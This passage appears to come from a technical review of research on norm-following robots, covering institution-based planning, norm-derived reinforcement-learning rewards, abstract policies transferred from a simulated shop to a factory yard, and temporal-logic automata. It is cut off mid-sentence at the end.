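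This is impractical, since a variable could take any possible course as its value. Tomic and colleagues therefore assume that state variables stay constant over stretches of time, and use one variable for each stretch. For Roby's "give", the stretches are moment 1 (off), moments 2 to 3 (on) and moment 4 (off). To check N9, the program compares the end of each stretch of giving to the start of each stretch of taking. Here giving ends at moment 3 and taking starts at moment 4, so the constraint holds.

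During planning, the trajectory is unknown, so the planner searches through possible timelines for the state variables and uses the constraints to reject those that break a norm. Because the norms are hard constraints, the planner cannot find a plan if no trajectory complies with all of them, and adherence gives no way to choose the least bad option. Tomic and colleagues left sanctions for future work because they considered the importance of sanctions for robotics unclear.

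The system was tested in a smart apartment with Pepper, a humanoid robot, using coloured sponges as money and goods. In one scenario, a Pepper robot watched two people trade. The system accepted the trade when the buyer gave the yellow sponge before taking the blue one, and rejected it when the buyer took the blue sponge first. In another scenario, a robot replaced the human buyer and a battery box replaced the blue sponge. In a third, two robots traded with each other. Only the grounding changed between scenarios, and the planner produced new plans from the same institution.

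An apparently earlier version of the paper instead demonstrates a children's game in which a catcher chases a runner, who must say a word beginning with each letter on the floor. Tomic and colleagues replaced a robot runner with a child by changing the grounding. They report no success rates for these demonstrations, which are proofs of concept. The demonstrations show that the same institution can be used with different agents and objects, provided that someone supplies the grounding and, for the watching robot, a program that recognises giving and taking.

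### Robots that guided visitors

Some norms contain words, such as "comfortable", that no list of objects can define. In *Towards Institutions for Mixed Human-Robot Societies*, Tomic, Wasik and colleagues (2018) simulated robots that guided visitors to a room. They planned to test whether following human norms makes robots more acceptable to people. Wasik and colleagues then ran this test with real robots.

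They added a mechanism called norm realization, which Roelofsen Wasik (2020) later made the core of her doctoral thesis. It turns a norm into settings for a robot's movement. One of the norms was that robots following behind a group should keep a comfortable distance from the people. Its realization has five steps:

1. The program checks whether the norm applies, which requires that it knows where the visitors are and that they are following the leading robot.
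2. It selects the setting to change, in this case a repulsive field around each visitor that pushes the following robot away.
3. It chooses the values, with a range of 1.6 metres for adults and 2.2 metres for children.
4. It applies them to the robot's movement.
5. It checks afterwards whether the robot is at least that far from every visitor.

The study consisted of 30 runs. In each of the first 20, two people followed a leading robot down a corridor, while another robot followed in formation and tried to comply with the norms. In the next room, a Pepper robot described objects and the leading robot drove up to them. The 40 participants, researchers and students aged 19 to 46, rated the robots on a five-point scale. Half of them had received an explanation of the robots' roles beforehand. The other ten runs had one participant each, who stopped following for about five seconds on the way.

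The follower robot kept the comfortable distance on average. It did worse with a second norm, which required it to position itself so that the visitors stayed behind the leader. Wasik and colleagues allowed an error of 0.65 metres, but on average the robot stayed within it for only about five seconds. The error then grew to about 1.5 metres and stayed there until the end of the 24-second walk. Judging by the logs, the cause was probably the robot's safety speed limit of 1 metre per second.

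In the runs with one participant, the robots reacted to the interruption as intended. Once the visitor was more than 3.2 metres behind, the leading robot stopped and the following robot moved closer, aiming for a distance of 1 metre to encourage the visitor to return. When the visitor caught up, both robots resumed their earlier behaviour.

The ratings did not support the hypothesis. Participants found the following robot the least understandable and least natural of the three. It was the only one that explicitly acted on social rules, but participants did not notice this. The talking robot got the best scores. Explaining the robots' roles beforehand made no significant difference.

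This is weak evidence against norm-following itself. The three robots had different jobs, one of them was a talking humanoid, and no group saw the same following robot with its norms switched off. The robot also broke its formation norm for most of the walk, so participants may have been rating a robot that could not keep up. Wasik and colleagues conclude that designers should always check norms against what users expect in each application. In their system, designers can redefine "comfortable" by changing the distances in the robot's stored knowledge about people, without changing the norm or the program that steers the formation.

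## Turning norms into rewards and abstract policies, 2019–2020

The robots in the 2018 systems did not learn. In their 2019 preprint, Tomic and colleagues kept the institution but used it to train a reinforcement learning agent. They presented this line of work at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence on 31 August 2020 as *Learning Normative Behaviors through Abstraction*.

The preprint makes two proposals, and a designer could adopt either without the other. One is to compute the agent's rewards from the states of the norms. The other is to describe the agent's inputs and outputs in institutional categories, so that a trained policy still works after the grounding changes.

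### From trajectory to reward

The shop institution in the preprint has one role (Buyer), two actions (GetGoods and Pay) and two artifacts (Goods and PayPlace). The three norms in its basic version require the buyer to get the goods, to pay at the place of payment, and to get the goods before paying. The grounding links Buyer to the robot Robby, GetGoods to "pick", Pay to "transfer", Goods to the battery and PayPlace to the cash register.

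During training, the following cycle repeats:

1. The policy chooses an action, such as a step forward or a grasp, and the simulator computes the new state.
2. A program, the "institutional model", adds the new values of certain state variables to its record of the trajectory. It needs only the variables that appear in the norms' definitions, such as whether the robot is picking something up, which object it is using and where it is.
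3. The program uses the grounding to find out which agents, behaviours and objects each norm concerns. It then works out whether the trajectory so far fulfils the norm, violates it or does neither.
4. A reward function takes each norm's state before and after the step and returns a number.
5. The learning algorithm uses this number to update the policy, as it would with any other reward.

The program can save space by recording the intervals during which a variable stays constant, as the 2018 planner did. Norms also tend to share variables, so doubling the number of norms doesn't necessarily double the size of the record.

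The learning algorithm handles only the number, not the norms themselves. Tomic and colleagues therefore claim that their method does not depend on a particular algorithm, although they acknowledge testing only one, Proximal Policy Optimization, which trains a neural network to output action probabilities.

The preprint's reward designs do not reward the task separately. Getting the battery is one of the buyer's obligations, so the institution specifies both what the robot should achieve and how it should behave. This removes the incentive to steal that a robot has when it is rewarded just for leaving with a battery. It also uses "norm" more broadly than usual, since a customer who leaves an ordinary shop without buying anything has broken no rule.

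If a designer added a task reward, the trade-off would return. Suppose the robot gets 1 for leaving with the battery and another 1 if it has complied with every norm, and the discount factor is 0.99. Complying then earns a higher discounted reward only if the detour to the till takes fewer than 69 steps, because 2 × 0.99⁶⁹ is slightly less than 1.

### Three reward designs

A norm can be fulfilled, violated or neutral, which gives nine pairs of old and new state. Tomic and colleagues describe three ways of turning these pairs into rewards.

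A short procedure goes through the norms and returns 0 as soon as it finds one that is not fulfilled, or 1 if all are fulfilled. The simulator starts a new episode when the procedure returns 1 or after 2,000 steps without success. The robot loses 0.0001 at every step, which encourages it to finish quickly.

This design gives the robot very little to learn from. The robot gets nothing for picking up the battery until it has also paid, and a robot that steals the battery gets an adherence reward of 0, the same as one that never moves. If the robot transfers money before it has picked anything up, nothing it does later in the episode can fulfil "get the goods before paying", because the early payment stays in the record.

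**Fixed rewards for changes of norm state.** The robot gets a fixed reward whenever a norm goes from neutral to fulfilled, and it may get a penalty when a norm goes from neutral to violated, so it receives feedback about each norm separately. The definitions prevent the robot from collecting the same reward repeatedly by fulfilling a norm, undoing it and fulfilling it again. An obligation such as "must get the goods" stays fulfilled once the robot has done the act. A "before" norm can lose its fulfilled state but cannot regain it, because the out-of-order act remains part of the trajectory.

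Tomic and colleagues point out a different problem. When there are two temporal norms, the robot can break one and still collect rewards from the other and from every norm that follows.

The preprint uses the term "dynamic feedback" for making the reward for one norm depend on other norms. Its main example is stopping all further rewards after a violation. The preprint's version divides a reward of 1 equally among the norms and adds another 1 for full adherence.

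An extended version of the shop shows how the designs differ. It adds two norms, which require the buyer to exit at the door and to pay before exiting. With five norms in total, each is worth 0.2. The table applies the preprint's definitions to invented visits. It ignores discounting, step penalties and penalties for violations, and assumes that a violation cancels any other reward in the same step. The last two columns also leave out the extra reward for adherence.

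| What the robot does | Norms not fulfilled at the end | Full adherence only | Fixed rewards | Rewards stop after a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the battery, pays, leaves | None | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pays, takes the battery, leaves | Goods before payment (violated) | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Takes the battery, leaves | Payment before exit (violated); payment and goods before payment (both neutral) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
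| Takes the battery, leaves, comes back and pays | Payment before exit (violated) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Takes a drill, pays, takes the battery, leaves | Goods before payment (neutral) | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A robot that pays on the way in breaks the norm "goods before payment". Under fixed rewards, it still gets 0.2 each for paying at the till, getting the goods, leaving by the door and paying before it leaves, for a total of 0.8. This behaviour is a local optimum, meaning that small changes lower the reward even though a quite different behaviour would earn more. If the robot only drops the early payment, its reward falls to 0.4. To earn more than 0.8, it must also learn to go to the till after visiting the shelf.

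A penalty for the violation would lower the 0.8, but skipping the payment would become the better option only if the penalty exceeded 0.4, and the robot would then learn to steal. Stopping the rewards works better here because paying first then earns nothing, so the robot has no incentive to learn to do it.

The last row of the table shows a loophole that stopping the rewards does not close. The formula for "before" does not check what the robot picked up, so paying for a drill fulfils "goods before payment". Taking the battery afterwards only returns the norm to neutral, as in the earlier supermarket example, so the rewards continue. If the robot can carry two items, it can collect all five rewards and leave with a battery it has not paid for. It misses only the extra reward for adherence, which requires every norm to be fulfilled at once. Tomic and colleagues do not report a robot doing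 this, but the example shows why the adherence reward is still needed alongside the smaller ones. A penalty for going from fulfilled to neutral would also help.

Stopping the rewards after a violation also has a drawback, because a robot that has left without paying then gains nothing by coming back to pay or by avoiding a second violation. Under fixed rewards, it would gain 0.4 by coming back to pay, so that design happens to encourage what a contrary-to-duty obligation would require.

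Tomic and colleagues also describe a variant that restarts the episode immediately after a violation. This saves training time and avoids updating the policy on steps that carry no information about the norms. The robot also receives the step penalties it would have collected by the end of the episode, because otherwise it could escape them by breaking a norm quickly.

The step penalties for a whole episode add up to 0.2, but spread over 2,000 steps and discounted at 0.99, they are worth only about 0.01 at the start. Imposing them all at once therefore penalises an early violation much more than carrying on would. The variant also means that the robot is never in the street with an unpaid battery in its hand, so it cannot learn what to do there.

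### Inputs and outputs in institutional categories

Computing rewards from norms does not alone make a policy reusable. An ordinary policy, as in the earlier example of the battery and the box, learns to respond to the numbers that describe one particular object. If someone links Goods to the drill, the institutional model starts rewarding the robot for getting the drill, but the network and its inputs stay the same. The robot keeps fetching the battery until it learns from the new rewards to fetch the drill.

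Tomic and colleagues avoid this by using the grounding to build the inputs as well as the rewards. They sort state variables into classes by what they describe, such as position, colour or whether a behaviour is active. All position variables form one class, whatever they refer to. The grounding then selects the variables in each class that belong to grounded agents, behaviours and objects. The resulting list always has the same length and order, with entries such as "position of the goods" and "position of the place of payment".

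In the simulated shop, the robot has a sensor that casts seven rays in different directions and detects what each ray hits and how far away it is. Other inputs indicate whether an object is near and whether the robot is holding it. The following table shows some of these inputs when the goods change from the battery to the drill.

| Input to the abstract policy | Goods linked to the battery | Goods linked to the drill |
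|---|---|---|
| Distance to the goods along a ray | Distance to the battery | Distance to the drill |
| Goods are near | Battery is near | Drill is near |
| Robot holds the goods | Robot holds the battery | Robot holds the drill |
| Something else is there | The drill or another ungrounded item | The battery or another ungrounded item |

The network's weights stay the same. It learned to approach whatever appears in the "goods" inputs, so it now approaches the drill and passes by the battery. The institutional model uses the same new grounding and therefore counts getting the drill as compliance.

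On the output side, the policy chooses an institutional action such as Pay, and the grounding determines which behaviour carries it out. If a designer links Pay to handing over cash instead of a wireless transfer, the same output triggers the new behaviour. But most of the robot's actions on a visit are steps and turns, which the shop institution has no category for. The policy remains useful on a new robot only if these movements work in roughly the same way, and the grounding doesn't ensure that.

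Selecting inputs in this way also reduces their number, from 162 in the preprint's full input vector to 39 in the abstract one, because a single number now indicates the presence of any ungrounded object. With fewer inputs, a learner has fewer situations to explore. Large state spaces have remained a difficulty in research on norms. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) still describe the promising approaches as mostly geared to modest state spaces.

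Tomic and colleagues compare abstract policies to schemas, which psychologists describe as mental structures that hold generic knowledge about the world. The norms specify what ought to happen, the policy stores how to bring it about, and neither refers to a battery. They do not test this analogy against evidence about people in the preprint.

They also suggest, but did not try, using re-grounding during training. Suppose Goods means the battery, but the robot wanders about, takes a drill and pays for it. The visit earns no adherence reward, although it would comply with every norm of the basic institution under a grounding that links Goods to the drill. The program could search for such a grounding and reward the robot accordingly, so that more of its accidental purchases would serve as examples of correct behaviour.

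### Feeding the norms to the agent

An alternative is to keep the ordinary inputs and add the norms and the grounding to them. The network would still receive separate numbers for the battery and the drill, along with, for example, a mark on the item that currently counts as the goods. Tomic and colleagues acknowledge that this would give the agent enough information to connect objects with what the norms require. They reject it because a larger input vector makes learning harder, and they call abstraction the more practical approach. Their argument is plausible, but they did not test the two approaches against each other.

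The network would also have to learn what the marks mean. If the battery carried the mark in every training episode, the network could ignore the mark and learn to fetch the battery. Training would therefore have to vary the grounding. An abstract policy avoids this step because a program outside the network has already applied the grounding.

The abstract policy generalises over groundings but not over norms. If a shop changes its norm from paying after picking up goods to paying in advance, the policy's inputs still describe the goods and the till as before, so it keeps picking up the goods first and needs retraining. A network that receives the norms as extra input could in principle respond to the change, provided that its training included both kinds of shop.

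Tomic and colleagues claim only that a policy can transfer between groundings "in principle", wherever a new setting has the same or similar categories and features. They write that in practice, transfer may depend on further similarities between the settings. At present, a human engineer has to judge whether a policy can be reused and supply the grounding. Tomic and colleagues leave open how a system could find a grounding by itself.

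### What the policy can remember

The institutional model has the whole trajectory, but the policy chooses each action from the current input alone. For temporal norms, that input must therefore include the relevant part of the past.

The inputs include flags that show whether the robot has already executed its behaviours, which supply some of the missing memory. Suppose the robot is at the till with the battery in its hand. It should pay if the "transfer" flag is off and go to the door if the flag is on. Without the flag, the two situations could look identical, and the robot would have the same problem as the one with the merged state at the till.

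The flags do not record the order of events, so both are on after "pick, then pay" and after "pay, then pick". In the extended shop, leaving by the door completes an adherent visit only in the first case, so merging the two fails the general condition for safe merging.

The consequences depend on the reward design. If rewards stop after a violation, a robot that paid too early can gain nothing more, so walking to the door is as good as any other action. The merge then leaves the best action unchanged but makes learning noisier, because the network has to predict a single value for a situation in which the remaining reward is either 1.4 (0.2 for each of the two exit norms and 1 for adherence) or 0, ignoring discounting and step penalties. If violations restart the episode, this problem does not arise, because a robot that pays first never gets to pick anything up afterwards. If both flags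 are on, the robot must have picked something up before it paid.

The flags are thus a reasonable memory for this shop and this way of training. They are less suited to some other norms because, like the label "has paid", they do not show which items the robot has paid for or whether it paid before leaving. A norm such as "pay within 100 steps of taking the goods" would also require a clock.

One remedy would be to give the policy the norm states that the institutional model already computes, in addition to the two flags. The policy would still need the flags because "goods before payment" is neutral both when the robot has just arrived and when it has picked up the battery, but paying violates the norm in the first case and fulfils it in the second. The flags and the norm state determine how any further pick or payment will change the state of "goods before payment", so the policy would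 need no other memory for that norm. A norm with a different structure would need its own check.

### Objects that the grounding leaves out

The abstract policy can detect an ungrounded object but not identify it. This is harmless if no norm distinguishes that object from the others. Within a single institution, the method offers some protection, because any object that a norm mentions belongs to an artifact, so the grounding selects that object's variables for the input.

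The policy may be unable to learn norms that the designer did not include. A customer in the aisle has no role in the basic shop institution, so the policy's input may represent a person and a drill in the same way. If robots should keep 1.6 metres away from adults but are allowed to go right up to a drill, the policy lacks the information it needs to comply, however long it trains.

Tomic and colleagues acknowledge that handling one institution at a time is limiting, because people in a shop also follow general norms, such as not bumping into others or making too much noise. They propose studying how institutions relate to each other, so that a gas station, for example, could inherit the obligation to pay from a more general trading institution.

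A designer can add a missing norm by hand, for instance by creating a role for bystanders and linking it to the people in the shop. But the existing network has no weights for the new role's inputs, so it would need new input connections and further training before bystanders could affect its output.

This also qualifies Tomic and colleagues' suggestion for real robots, which is to train an abstract policy in simulation, link it to a physical robot through a new grounding, and let the robot learn the remaining details on the job. They describe such a policy as already "safe" from the normative point of view. At best, this holds for the norms in the institution used to train it, and they themselves ask whether people can identify a "critical mass" of norms that would ensure the expected behaviour in all circumstances.

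## The shop and factory experiments

Tomic and colleagues tested norm-based rewards and abstract policies in five simulated experiments, which they describe as proofs of concept. They built a shop in a game engine, with a robot called Robby, a cash register and up to 13 items for sale. They randomised the items between training episodes. Robby can step forward or backward, turn left or right, pick up an item, transfer money and open a door.

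Tomic and colleagues simplified each of these behaviours to a single step because they wanted to study the choice of behaviours, not skills such as grasping. A grasp therefore cannot fail halfway, and a violation cannot go unnoticed during a long action, as the torn packaging did in the earlier example of options.

Tomic and colleagues used the Proximal Policy Optimization algorithm to train a network with three layers of 256 units. They kept the algorithm's settings the same throughout, having chosen them after pilot tests that they do not report. They repeated the training ten times for each learning curve because separate runs of the same algorithm can produce quite different results.

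### More items on the shelves

In the first experiment, the shop had three items, and Robby was rewarded only for fully adhering to the basic institution. Robby learned to comply using the standard inputs, and the best of the ten runs came close to the optimal policy. An agent can therefore learn compliant behaviour from a reward computed from norms without abstraction of the inputs, at least in a shop small enough for it to sometimes complete a purchase by accident.

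The second experiment kept the same reward but put 13 items in the shop. Only one of ten runs succeeded with the standard 162 inputs, whereas almost all runs with the 39 abstract inputs came close to optimal behaviour. Tomic and colleagues give no exact count for the abstract runs and no statistical test. But even if only eight of the ten abstract runs succeeded, Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a probability of about 0.005 that a difference at least this large would arise by chance. The difference is very likely real, but its cause remains unclear.

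The abstract network's advantage probably comes from what it can learn from its few successes, rather than from how the robot explores. Before the first reward, both networks can learn only from the small penalty for each step, so Robby should move about almost at random and complete a purchase about equally rarely with either input. The standard network has to learn which of 162 numbers mattered, while the abstract one has only 39 candidates, with the goods and the till already set apart from everything else.

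### Why the abstract inputs helped

Tomic and colleagues attribute the improvement to the smaller state space. But the abstract input is also better chosen, because the grounding has already picked out the one item that matters, and the norms determine which item that is. The second experiment changes the size of the input and the selection of its contents together. Tomic and colleagues did not run the controls in the following table, which would help to separate the two effects.

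| Control | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Abstract inputs, padded to 162 with irrelevant readings | Whether the length of the input matters |
| 39 random mixtures of the original 162 readings | Whether any short input would do |
| 39 inputs that an engineer picks by looking only at the task | Whether the norms select anything that the task would not |
| All 162 inputs, plus a mark on the item that counts as the goods | Whether the network can make the selection itself |
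| Either input, with a reward only for leaving with the battery | How often Robby steals without norms |

The control with an engineer matters most for the claim about norms. An engineer who wanted Robby to carry a battery to the till, but had never heard of institutions, would also keep the readings for the battery and the till, because the task involves exactly the objects that this shop's norms mention. A norm such as keeping away from other customers would add inputs that the task does not need, making the norm-based input longer than the task-based one and possibly slowing learning. The experiment supports the claims that restricting the input to relevant objects makes learning easier and that a grounded institution can pick out those objects automatically. It gives no reason to think that norms pick them out better than a description of the task would.

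The control without norms would give a baseline for how often Robby steals. Since the only positive rewards came from norms, the experiments could show that Robby can learn to do several things in the right order, but not that norms would stop it from taking a more rewarding shortcut.

### From the shop to a factory yard

The third experiment tested whether a trained abstract policy still works after the grounding changes. Tomic and colleagues took the policy trained to buy a battery in the second experiment and linked Goods to the drill instead. Robby found the drill, picked it up and went to the till to pay.

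Re-grounding puts the drill's readings where the battery's used to be. The test therefore confirms that the mechanism works as designed, but it requires little generalisation from the network.

The factory yard demanded more. There, a robot called Forky has to find a box on a conveyor belt, lift it and bring it to the hatch of a container for disposal. Tomic and colleagues reused the shop institution with this grounding:

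| Category | Shop | Factory yard |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Robby | Forky |
| GetGoods | Pick up | Lift |
| Pay | Transfer money | Leave the box |
| Goods | The battery | One of the boxes |
| PayPlace | The cash register | The hatch |

Forky moves half as fast as Robby, and the yard is larger than the shop and laid out somewhat differently. The boxes also move along the belt, and sometimes there is no box in the yard. Even so, with the shop policy and no further training, Forky lifted the right box and reached the hatch in most episodes, though Tomic and colleagues do not say how many.

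Tomic and colleagues also trained a policy from scratch in the yard, again with abstract inputs. It achieved nothing significant in ten runs of 4 million steps each. Since the inputs and norms were the same, the comparison isolates the effect of training in the shop first. The abstract inputs alone were not enough in the yard, but they made it possible to train in an easier environment and transfer the result. The researchers similarly suggest that a simple environment makes it easier to learn the features that lead to compliance, without the distraction of moving objects.

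It is less clear that norms contributed much to the success. Leaving a box at a hatch is not paying in any ordinary sense, and the word "Pay" has no effect on the network. In the shop, the policy learned to go to one object, do something there, then go to a second object and do something else. A policy trained to fetch and carry, with hand-written rewards and no institution, might have transferred just as well if someone had relabelled its inputs in the same way.

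In the yard, the three norms also describe the job. A forklift that drops the box halfway has failed at its task but has not wronged anyone, and nothing in the yard is equivalent to leaving with a battery without paying for it. The experiment therefore measured whether the robot's skill at the task transferred, not its restraint.

Tomic and colleagues call the two environments "normatively-equivalent", but this equivalence results from their choice of factory. A harder test would use several sites that other people had designed, with an engineer looking for a grounding for each one afterwards. The share of sites where this worked would give some indication of how widely abstract policies can transfer, which a single well-matched example cannot provide.

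Training the shop policy for another 200,000 steps in the yard did not help either. Forky did no better, and its average reward began to fall. Tomic and colleagues take this as a sign that learning in the yard is difficult. The extra training was only a twentieth of what the policy trained from scratch received, so performance might have recovered in a longer run. Still, continued learning made a working policy worse in the one case they tried, which does not fit well with their suggestion that real robots could start from a simulated policy and continue to learn more safely and quickly than from scratch.

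### Leaving by the door, and a second robot

The fourth experiment used the extended shop, which adds two norms about leaving, and rewarded agents separately for following each norm and for following all of them. Tomic and colleagues compared two ways of handling a violation, stopping all later rewards and restarting the episode, and tried each with both kinds of input.

The two ways gave similar results, though restarting did slightly better. With the standard inputs, the average reward rose steadily, but not every run came close to the best policy within 4 million steps. Combining abstract inputs with separate rewards worked best.

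Separate rewards seem to help a good deal, because the standard inputs did better in the fourth experiment than in the second even though Robby had more to learn. But the results aren't directly comparable, since the maximum reward was about 1 in the second experiment and almost 2 in the fourth, where an incomplete purchase also earned something. Measuring the effect of the separate rewards would require training in the extended shop with the reward for full adherence only, a condition Tomic and colleagues do not report.

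The benefit also doesn't depend on norms, because a programmer could write a checklist that gives the same rewards at the same moments, and the learning algorithm would learn the same thing from it. The institution saves the programmer from writing a new checklist for each shop. The factory experiment illustrates this, since the program computed the rewards there from the same norms.

In the fifth experiment, a second robot called Kobby acted as the seller. It could move around and accept or decline payments from nearby robots. Two new norms required the seller to receive payment at the till, and the buyer to pay at the same time as the seller received it. Each robot had its own abstract policy, and the two policies trained in parallel. Each robot got rewards for the norms for its own role, and both got the reward for full adherence. Both policies came close to optimal.

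Paying "at the same time" is a strict requirement when every behaviour lasts one step. If the definition follows the pattern of the one for "before", every payment in the episode must coincide with every receipt. If Robby pays one step too early, the robots can no longer fulfil the norm in that episode, even if they synchronise later. Their success is therefore decent evidence that norms spanning two roles can teach coordination. But the robots learned together, and each may have adapted to the other's habits. Pairing Robby with a seller that had trained with a different buyer, or with a person, would test this. The experiment also had no run with standard inputs, so it does not show that the robots needed abstraction to coordinate.

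The fifth experiment puts two robots in the same shop with no norm against bumping into each other. This also illustrates a limit that Tomic and colleagues acknowledge: they use one institution at a time, with no hierarchy above it. It would have been a stronger test to add norms that the robots could break while still shopping correctly, and that conflict with the quickest route to the till, than to add steps to the purchase.

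Tomic and colleagues also mention an early attempt to build norms out of other norms. They defined "before" in terms of two "must" norms, and the agent learned to fulfil both in the right order. They give no figures for this attempt. They would like to go further and store each norm in its own small policy, so that a system could combine and ground these policies as needed.

### Learning curves and violations

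Apart from a few remarks such as "in most of the episodes", the preprint reports its results as learning curves, which plot average reward against training steps. A curve that reaches the maximum implies that the robot fulfils every norm, since it cannot get the full reward otherwise. Below the maximum, very different behaviour can produce the same average.

In the fourth experiment, rewards stop after a violation. Without the step penalties, a compliant visit earns 2, and a visit in which Robby takes the battery and walks out earns 0.2. An average of 1.1 could therefore come from a robot that complies on half its visits and steals on the other half, or from one that complies on 55% of its visits and touches nothing on the rest. A shopkeeper would not consider these robots equally good. The difference matters most for the standard inputs, where some runs never got close to the maximum.

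Counts of violations would have distinguished the two, and collecting them would have taken almost no extra work because the institutional model already tracks the state of each norm. Counts from the training period also matter if a robot will keep learning among people. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little report such counts for a simulated supermarket. Their program monitors 12 norms, including norms against shoplifting, blocking the exit and standing too close to other customers. Early in training, an ordinary Q-learning agent with a fixed shopping list could commit more than 50 violations in an episode.

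### Later evidence on transfer

Scheutz and Little also show that norms are harder to transfer when they are not abstract. Their learner watches agents that follow the norms and records which actions they take at each position in the shop. It then commits no violations in a deterministic simulation, but its rules concern particular squares of one floor plan and, as they acknowledge, do not transfer easily to supermarkets with other layouts. The norm "pay at the place of payment" avoids this problem because it does not refer to particular squares, although someone still has to specify where the place of payment is. Scheutz and Little leave transfer between environments to future work. In *Symplex*, Deane and Ray also aim for norms that carry over to similar environments, by learning them as logical constraints.

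Compliance may be the difficult part. Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who try to explain why societies keep rules that bring no material benefit, argue that the skills for enforcing norms transfer readily from one norm to another. They contrast enforcement with compliance, which implies that the skills for compliance transfer less well. In the shop, a robot that can recognise a theft in general would still have to learn each route that avoids one.

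*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurements. An agent enters a simulated community, such as a café, where everyone is subject to an arbitrary norm that the newcomer does not know, for example which door to leave by. The simulator marks anyone who breaks the norm with a red cross. After a learning phase, the agent starts a new episode, on the same layout or an unseen one, and succeeds only if it reaches two goals without breaking the norm.

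Li and colleagues built every test episode so that the shortest route breaks the norm, which gives the agent an incentive to violate it that Robby never had. A planner that ignores the norm reaches all its goals but has a success rate of zero, because it breaks the norm every time. This planner provides the norm-free baseline that the shop experiments lacked. The table gives success rates over 50 norms.

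| Agent | Same layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network, two versions | 8.0% and 12.7% | 2.0% for both |
| Claude Opus 5, norm not given | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, norm not given | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, norm given | 90.7% | 88.7% |

A deep Q-network is a neural-network version of Q-learning. Li and colleagues trained a separate one for each norm, for a million steps, with penalties for violations. Most of the networks' successes on the familiar layout involved norms about which places an agent may enter. On those norms, the success rates of the two versions fell from 33.3% and 44.4% to 8.3% on new layouts. One would expect this drop if the networks had learned positions on one map instead of categories such as "the forbidden zone". On most other norms, they had almost no success even on the familiar layout, so there was little to transfer.

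One of the two versions kept more of its skill than of its compliance on new layouts. The share of goals it reached fell only from 16.0% to 11.3%, while its success rate without violations fell from 12.7% to 2.0%. The two measures are not fully comparable, because the first gives credit for reaching one goal out of two. Even so, the gap is a reason for caution about the factory result, because Tomic and colleagues describe only in general terms how often Forky reached the hatch and give no count of violations.

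The performance of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two large language models, dropped much less on new layouts. They carry what they have learned into the test as a sentence about the norm, which need not refer to any particular map. When GPT-5.6 Sol was given the correct norm at the outset, a setup closer to that of Tomic and colleagues' robots, its success rate roughly doubled and again fell only slightly on new layouts. Most of its difficulty therefore lay in finding out the norm rather than in applying it in a new place.

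This fits the idea that norms stated in general terms transfer better than habits tied to one place. But it supports abstract policies only indirectly, because the language models differ from the Q-networks in many ways besides how they represent the norm, including their size and their training before the café task. A more direct test would train the same Q-network twice, once on the plain map and once on inputs such as "distance to the forbidden zone" and "distance to the permitted door", and compare how many violations each version commits on a new layout.

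## Automata that record what a norm requires, 2018–2024

Robby's flags recorded enough of the past for one shop, but other norms may require a different record. To get this record, a designer can write the norm as a logical formula, which a program translates into a finite automaton. The automaton moves between a fixed number of states as events occur, and its current state replaces the full history.

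### Temporal logic over finite traces

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes how the truth of basic propositions changes over time. A formula is true or false of a trace, which is a sequence of moments with the propositions that hold at each one. In the shop, the labelling function produces the trace, using labels such as "pick", "pay" and "exit". Besides ¬ (not) and ∧ (and), the logic has temporal operators:

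| Operator | Name | True at a moment if |
|---|---|---|
| ○p | Next | p holds at the next moment |
| ◇p | Eventually | p holds now or at some later moment |
| □p | Always | p holds now and at every later moment |
| p U q | Until | q holds now or later, and p holds at every moment before that |
| p R q | Release | q holds up to and including the first moment at which p holds, or to the end if p never does |

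LTL originally dealt with infinite traces. Its finite version, LTLf, suits tasks that end, such as a visit to a shop.

Take the norm "after picking up goods, do not exit until you have paid". Its violation specification is

◇(pick ∧ (¬pay U exit))

At some moment the robot picks something up, and from then on it does not pay until it exits.

### An automaton for the shop

A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states, one of which is the initial state, and a rule that gives the next state for each current state and set of labels. Some states are accepting. Every LTLf formula has an automaton that ends in an accepting state exactly when the trace satisfies the formula. If the robot performs at most one of the three acts at a time, the automaton for the shop formula works as follows:

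- **Clear** is the initial state. Picking something up leads to Unpaid.
- **Unpaid** means that the robot has picked something up since it last paid. Paying leads back to Clear, and exiting leads to Violated.
- **Violated** is the accepting state, and no event leads out of it.

All other events leave the state unchanged. The table runs the automaton on two visits.

| Moment | First visit | State afterwards | Second visit | State afterwards |
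|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Picks up the battery | Unpaid | Picks up the battery | Unpaid |
| 2 | Walks to the till | Unpaid | Walks to the door | Unpaid |
| 3 | Pays | Clear | Exits | Violated |
| 4 | Walks to the door | Clear | | |
| 5 | Exits | Clear | | |

The automaton also meets the earlier condition for merging two histories, that every continuation must violate the norm after both or after neither. By a standard result in automata theory, the smallest automaton for a formula merges histories exactly when they meet this condition. Here it records only whether the robot has picked something up since its last payment.

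This formula closes a loophole in the "before" norm of Tomic and colleagues. A robot that pays for a battery and then picks up a drill returns to the Unpaid state, so leaving with the drill is a violation.

Other mistakes remain because the formula can only use the labels it contains. A robot that picks up two items and pays for one ends up in Clear. The automaton also records a violation when a robot puts the battery back on the shelf and leaves. A designer could fix this second mistake by adding a label "return" and replacing ¬pay with ¬(pay or return), but then returning one of two items would clear both.

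### Adding the automaton's state to the robot's

A penalty for leaving without paying depends on the past, so it is not a Markov reward. Running the automaton alongside the environment solves this by letting the agent learn over pairs (s, q), where s is the environment's state and q is the automaton's. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) describes this as a well-known idea and calls the result an extended MDP.

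Each step has three parts:

1. The agent chooses an action based on s and q, and the environment moves to s′ with its usual probability.
2. The automaton reads the labels and moves from q to q′.
3. The agent receives its task reward, plus the penalty if q′ is Violated.

The next pair and the reward depend only on the current pair and the action, which restores the Markov property. Q-learning therefore works without modification. A robot at the door with a battery has separate Q-values for (door, Clear) and (door, Unpaid), so it can learn to leave when q is Clear and turn back when q is Unpaid. It needs the current value of q, but not the formula or the automaton's rules.

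The cost is a larger state space. With N norms whose automata have n₁ to n_N states, the number of pairs grows from |S| to

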